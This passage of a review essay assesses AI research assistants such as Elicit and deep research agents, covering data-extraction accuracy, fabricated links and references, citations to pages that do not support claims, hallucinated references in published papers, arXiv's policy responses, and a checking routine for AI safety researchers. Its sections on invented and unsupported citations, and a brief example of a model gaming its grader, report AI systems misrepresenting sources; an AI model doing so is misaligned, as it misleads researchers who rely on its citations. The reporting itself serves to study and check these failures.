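Elicit more often leaves information out than makes it up. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's output in August and September 2024 with summaries that trained reviewers had written for a nursing website. The comparison covered seven variables in each of 20 randomised trials, or 140 comparisons in total. Elicit's answer was equal to the human one in 20.7% of cases and correct with added information in 29.3%. It was partly right but lacked something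 important in 45.7%, and was different or wrong in 4.3% (six cases).

Elicit gave fuller answers than the reviewers on study design in all 20 trials, but its answers on the effects of the intervention, which are usually what a review is meant to establish, were incomplete in 19 of 20. The software could not read figures at the time, though it now can. The human summaries were also an imperfect standard because reviewers differ in how much detail they record, and Bianchi and colleagues noted that a longer answer is not always better.

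In 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that a later version of Elicit extracted data with 95.6% accuracy on 319 tasks from 28 Cochrane reviews. The tasks covered methods, participants and interventions but not results, where Elicit had done worst in the nursing trials. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the later version extracts effects reliably.

Elicit's strongest claim is that its 1.0% hallucination rate matched that of experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. The claim is based on a randomised noninferiority trial, which tests whether one method is worse than another by more than a set margin. Elicit did not name the investigators or give the margin in its announcement. A hallucination rate also covers only invented content, so a tool could match human reviewers on it while omitting far more. In the nursing trials, omissions were about ten times as common as wrong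 answers.

Other tests of Elicit put its accuracy at around 90% or higher. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found that Elicit and ChatGPT both scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and a combined measure. They counted seven invented answers, or 4% of the extracted data. Two people normally extract the data separately. They proposed that an AI tool do the second extraction, and that the second person instead compare its output with the first person's and reconcile the differences. According to Elicit's March 2025 evaluation, the German consulting firm VDI/VDE reported 99.4% accuracy on a review of educational programmes, with nine errors in about 1,500 extractions. Much of this spread probably comes from how hard the questions were and whether the testers counted an incomplete answer as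 an error.

Results were lower on other platforms. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 81% across the ten that Pandey and colleagues tested. Nested Knowledge averaged 73% in the pancreatic cancer review, and a quarter of its cost extractions were incorrect. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found no invented data, which again suggests that readers should worry more about missing and misread values than about invented ones.

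People also make mistakes when extracting data. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* reports an experiment within six ongoing reviews, in which versions of Claude extracted data and a person checked each item. Across 9,341 items, 9.0% of the results were incorrect with this method, compared with 11.0% when people did all the work, and it saved a median of 41 minutes per study. This supports using a model together with a person, but it is little evidence about the accuracy of extractions that nobody has checked.

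### What carries over to AI safety

Nearly all of this evidence is biomedical, and there appears to be no published test of any of these tools on AI safety literature, so a safety researcher has to judge which results depend on features of medicine.

Coverage is the most obvious difference. Elicit still doesn't list LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which one early user missed, among the sources for its Systematic Review product. One of Undermind's makers said on Product Hunt that it included arXiv and many other preprint servers, so both products should find a safety paper posted on arXiv. Finding a result that exists only as a forum post still requires a tool that searches the web.

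Gaps in a tool's index limit its recall, however good its search is. Suppose 60 pieces of work bear on a question about reward hacking, and 24 of them exist only as forum posts, which the tool doesn't index. If it finds 95% of the rest, it returns about 34 of the 60, or 57%. Tang and colleagues' test could not have detected this loss because it counted only studies with a DOI, which forum posts generally lack. The comparisons in which academic search beat web search also scored only papers, so web search might trail by less on safety questions.

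The form of the question also matters. Lau and Golder found the highest recall on the fertility review, which had clearly defined treatments and outcomes, and the lowest on the two public health reviews, which had looser criteria. *Elicit* (Kung, 2023), a library review of an early version of the tool, also recommended it for questions of the form "Does x affect y?" Some safety questions fit that form, such as whether training against a monitor makes a model hide its reasoning. Others, such as whether a sufficiently capable system would resist correction, depend on arguments. They have no population or outcome for the software to match, and the most relevant work may use different terms.

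*Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing Elicit in an unfamiliar field. It used seven reviews from the environmental and life sciences. Elicit gave the team free accounts but had no part in the study's design. For each review, the team refined their extraction prompts on eight articles and tested them on eight others. Of 90 prompts, 70 exceeded 87% accuracy during refinement, but accuracy tended to fall on the new articles. When the team repeated the extractions from different accounts, the extracted values matched 90% of the time, but the supporting quotations matched only 46% of the time. Elicit's extractions also revealed eight errors in the data people had extracted.

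A similar drop seems likely with prompts written for safety papers, which have no standard reporting format. A medical trial report gives the number of participants, but a paper on deceptive behaviour in language models may report several models, prompts and graders, each with its own rate. A prompt for "the deception rate" could then return a real figure from the paper, but for the wrong condition. A possible remedy, based on Lagisz and colleagues' procedure, is to test each prompt on papers that were not used to write it.

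Searches are harder to test this way because AI safety has nothing like Cochrane's library of reviews to check the results against. A researcher can list works already known to be relevant, including forum posts, and see how many the tool finds, but a short list gives only a rough estimate of recall. If a tool finds all 20 works on a list, its true recall could still be as low as 86% at the usual 95% confidence level, since a tool with that recall would find all 20 about one time in 20. The calculation also assumes that the list is a random sample of the relevant work. Researchers tend to know the most cited papers, which are the easiest to find, so the tool's recall on obscure work is probably lower.

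## Whether the citations hold up, and what reliance on them does to research

A tool that finds the right papers can still cite them wrongly. Tests since 2025 suggest that invented references are fairly uncommon in these tools' output, and rarest in tools that cite only from a database of papers. Citations to real pages that don't support the claim are far more common and take longer to catch.

### Invented links and references

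Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the links that AI systems cite work. They classified a dead link as a page that once existed if the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, had a copy, and as fabricated if it didn't. This method can misclassify a real page as fabricated if the archive never saved it.

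The researchers compared ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on a benchmark of 100 research questions. They found no sign that 3.0% to 13.3% of the links, depending on the system, had ever existed. They report 53,090 links in total for this benchmark, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the total may include systems they left out of the analysis. They also asked three newer models 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, and 8.2% of the 168,021 links in the answers did not load.

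Deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that run a single search. The agents' average combines two products with very different rates. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, fabricated 13.3% and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's fabricated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. Google's agent cited about 113 links per question, about 15 of them fabricated, compared with one or two of OpenAI's 41. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect it.

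Fabricated links are fairly easy to remove. The researchers gave three models a short program, urlhealth, which tests each link and checks the archive, and let the models replace links that failed. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures exclude the 10% to 20% of links that the program couldn't classify, often because a site blocked automated visitors. In a sample of 600 of these links, 11% were dead, so perhaps another 1% to 2% of the final links were dead. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the program had already rejected.

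Academic search tools have a stronger safeguard. Tay explains that the software can label each paper it retrieves and have the model cite by label. Ordinary code then rejects any label that doesn't match a retrieved paper. Tay ran 50 references from Undermind and 50 from Consensus, another academic search tool, through a reference checker. It flagged seven of the 100 as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty details, such as a missing identifier. With no invented references among 50, either tool's true rate could still be as high as 6%, though the code check makes that unlikely. For Elicit, Tay cites older evidence, a study and a master's thesis from 2024 that found essentially no invented references.

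### Real sources that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. The team, from the consulting firm PwC, ran 14 models in the same kind of web-searching research agent on 130 questions. For each citation, they recorded whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the stated facts. A language model made the last two judgements, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions to calibrate it.

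For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 11 and GPT-5 Mini scored lowest.

These results show why a working link is weak evidence that a claim is true. Only one of GPT-5.4's links failed in 2,159 checks, but the pages supported just 47.7% of its claims. A reader who confirmed that a link opened would have learned almost nothing about the claim. For Claude Opus 4.5, ignoring the dead links barely raises the share of supported claims, assuming that a claim with a dead link also failed the fact check:

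P(supported, given that the link works) = 0.768 / 0.987 = 0.778

A search returns pages on the right topic, so the links usually look sensible. When the model then writes a sentence citing those pages, it may mix up facts from several of them or overstate a claim from one of them.

The true rates of support may be somewhat higher because the scoring was strict. The judge failed a claim if its support was uncertain, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been intended to support.

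Onweller and colleagues found that two models' factual accuracy fell when the models made more tool calls, such as web searches, before answering. Between 2 and 150 calls, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%, an average drop of 42 percentage points. At every number of calls tested, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. Several of the Claude percentages are consistent with samples of only 40 to 50 citations, so its decline is less certain than GPT-5.4's.

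This is a problem for literature reviews, because an agent that makes only two searches may cite accurately and still miss most of the relevant papers. One solution may be to have a model read one paper at a time to answer one question, as Elicit does when it extracts data. That would fit Ought's argument for small, checkable steps, but the experiment did not test it.

Neither of these studies included Perplexity. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested it alongside products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and You.com in August 2025. They used 168 questions on public controversies and 135 research questions from experts. The results for the deep research products, and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search, were:

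| System | Citations that support the statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
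| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40% to 80%. The lower end appears to come from their text, which lists Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, while their table lists it as 50.3%. Perplexity's results are hard to reconcile because more than half its citations were accurate, but almost none of its relevant statements had support. Support was judged by a language model whose ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.62), so small differences between systems mean little.

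The one-sided answers are a particular problem for contested questions in AI safety. The debate questions presupposed an answer, for example "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers even to opposite versions of the same question. A researcher who asks why process supervision fails to prevent reward hacking might likewise get accurate citations to papers that all support that premise.

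Newer models have since replaced those in all three studies, and may do better. None of the studies included Elicit or Undermind.

### What a quotation can prove

The makers reply that readers can catch such errors quickly if each claim comes with a quotation, as Elicit's extracted values do. Software can also confirm that the quoted words appear in the paper. Quotations therefore make the most common error much easier to find than links to long web pages do.

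A quotation shows only what one paper says in one place. Suppose a review reports that a model gamed its grader in 34% of runs, and quotes a sentence with that figure. Readers of that sentence wouldn't learn that the researchers' detector often mistook honest solutions for gaming, or that two papers missing from the review found no gaming. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the source passage and the reliability of the source.

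### Errors in the published record

Authors are also publishing invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (biomedicine). Some real references never match a database because of typing errors or gaps in coverage, so the researchers used the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT's release as a baseline and counted only the later increase over it as hallucinated.

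By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Extending the trend to December gave an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations for the year. Most affected papers had only a few. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When they traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

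Maxim Topaz and colleagues found a similar rise in biomedicine. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers had not been corrected.

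The two audits produced very different figures for fabricated references. Topaz's team found 4,046 over more than three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that number for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The smaller figure is probably an undercount because, according to Practical Neurology, Topaz's team excluded references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications they missed. The larger figure could be too high if ordinary matching failures have also become more common since 2022.

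Invented references have reached fields close to AI safety. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers appeared at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

None of these audits measures how well literature-review assistants perform, because the authors could have used any AI tool. Tay attributes almost all such fabrications to general chatbots that write references from memory. But the errors can still reach an assistant's users. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent works that other papers cite. If such an entry entered the database behind an academic tool, the tool could retrieve it and its code check would accept it as real.

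### arXiv's response

arXiv has tightened its practice in three steps. Since October 2025, its computer science section has required review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested the rationale, which was that these categories contained a lot of AI-generated text. AI-generated text was indeed more common in reviews, but there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds. The rule could also cut the Computers and Society category, which covers technology policy, by half. If arXiv turns away a safety review, its authors may post it on a forum instead, where academic search tools will not find it.

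In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the arXiv section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first, according to Research Information. CERN Courier (2026) describes this as enforcement of existing standards and says arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, so one person's unchecked reference could get a whole team banned. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

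The latest step is arXiv's cap of two papers a month per submitter, in force since 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions still rose to 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have.

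These rules do little about unsupported citations, which moderators could find only by reading the sources.

### Effects on researchers

An assistant makes it easier to cite a paper without reading it, though the evidence that researchers do this is indirect. Tay reports a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied reference entries without checking them, but some may still have read the papers. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a dentistry paper that cited a corrupted version of a preprint after ChatGPT suggested it. A co-author said the team had reviewed and verified the suggested references, and that this one had slipped in during drafting. Researchers also cited carelessly before AI, and a tool that puts the passage beside the claim may lead them to look at more sources. That seems more likely with Elicit's tables than with a report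 containing a hundred links.

Some people also worry that newcomers who rely on these tools will not learn to judge research. Zhao and colleagues found that authors on arXiv who cited non-existent works had previously published 62.1% fewer papers than comparable authors. This doesn't show that AI weakened anyone's judgement, because inexperienced authors may use AI more or know too little of the literature to notice a false title. By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group, so the tools may also have helped newcomers to write. To separate these effects, a training programme could randomly assign some participants to review papers without AI for a few months, then test how well all participants find flaws in an unfamiliar paper.

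Reliance on the same tools could also lead researchers to the same papers. When hallucinated references named real authors, those authors had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers were also skewed toward prominent authors. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work in which 90% of the valid references that language models produced were among the most-cited tenth of papers, but those models mostly wrote from memory. A search tool that ranks papers by relevance can have the opposite effect, as when Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed. The risk seems greatest when a researcher asks a chatbot for "the key papers" in a small field such as AI safety, where a few well-known groups could fill the whole list.

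The remaining worry is that AI produces work faster than people can check it. At arXiv, the number of submissions held for review has risen even faster than the rejection rate. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that these cases put "a major strain" on staff and volunteer moderators. The same problem can arise within one literature review, where checking 113 links at three minutes each would take more than five hours and could use up much of the time the tool had saved. Software can check whether sources exist, but a person still has to do the larger task of checking whether they support the claims, at least for the claims that matter most.

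### A checking routine

A researcher can keep the work manageable by checking important claims in full and sampling the rest.

1. **Check that every source exists.** Run the reference list through a checker, then look up anything it flags by its identifier, in a web search and in the journal's archive. Expect false alarms: all seven of the references flagged in Tay's test were real. Open forum posts by hand, since checkers match references against databases of academic work.
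2. **Read the sources behind the main conclusions.** Find the passage, then read the methods and limitations too. Check that the model, the measure and the conditions match the claim, and that the paper reports its own result instead of repeating someone else's.
3. **Test a random sample of the other citations.** If a share u of them lacks support, a sample of n will include at least one bad citation with probability 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ. With ten citations, that is 97% if 30% are bad, but only 40% if 5% are. If even one fails, check the rest or remove the claims that depend on them.
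4. **Ask the opposite question.** Run a new search for evidence against the conclusion, without revealing which answer is expected. Then look for known papers and forum posts that the tool should have found.
5. **Record what a person has read.** Mark each source as read in full, checked at the cited passage or seen only in the tool's summary, and do not cite anything in the last group. Co-authors can then see what still needs checking before they put their names on the paper.
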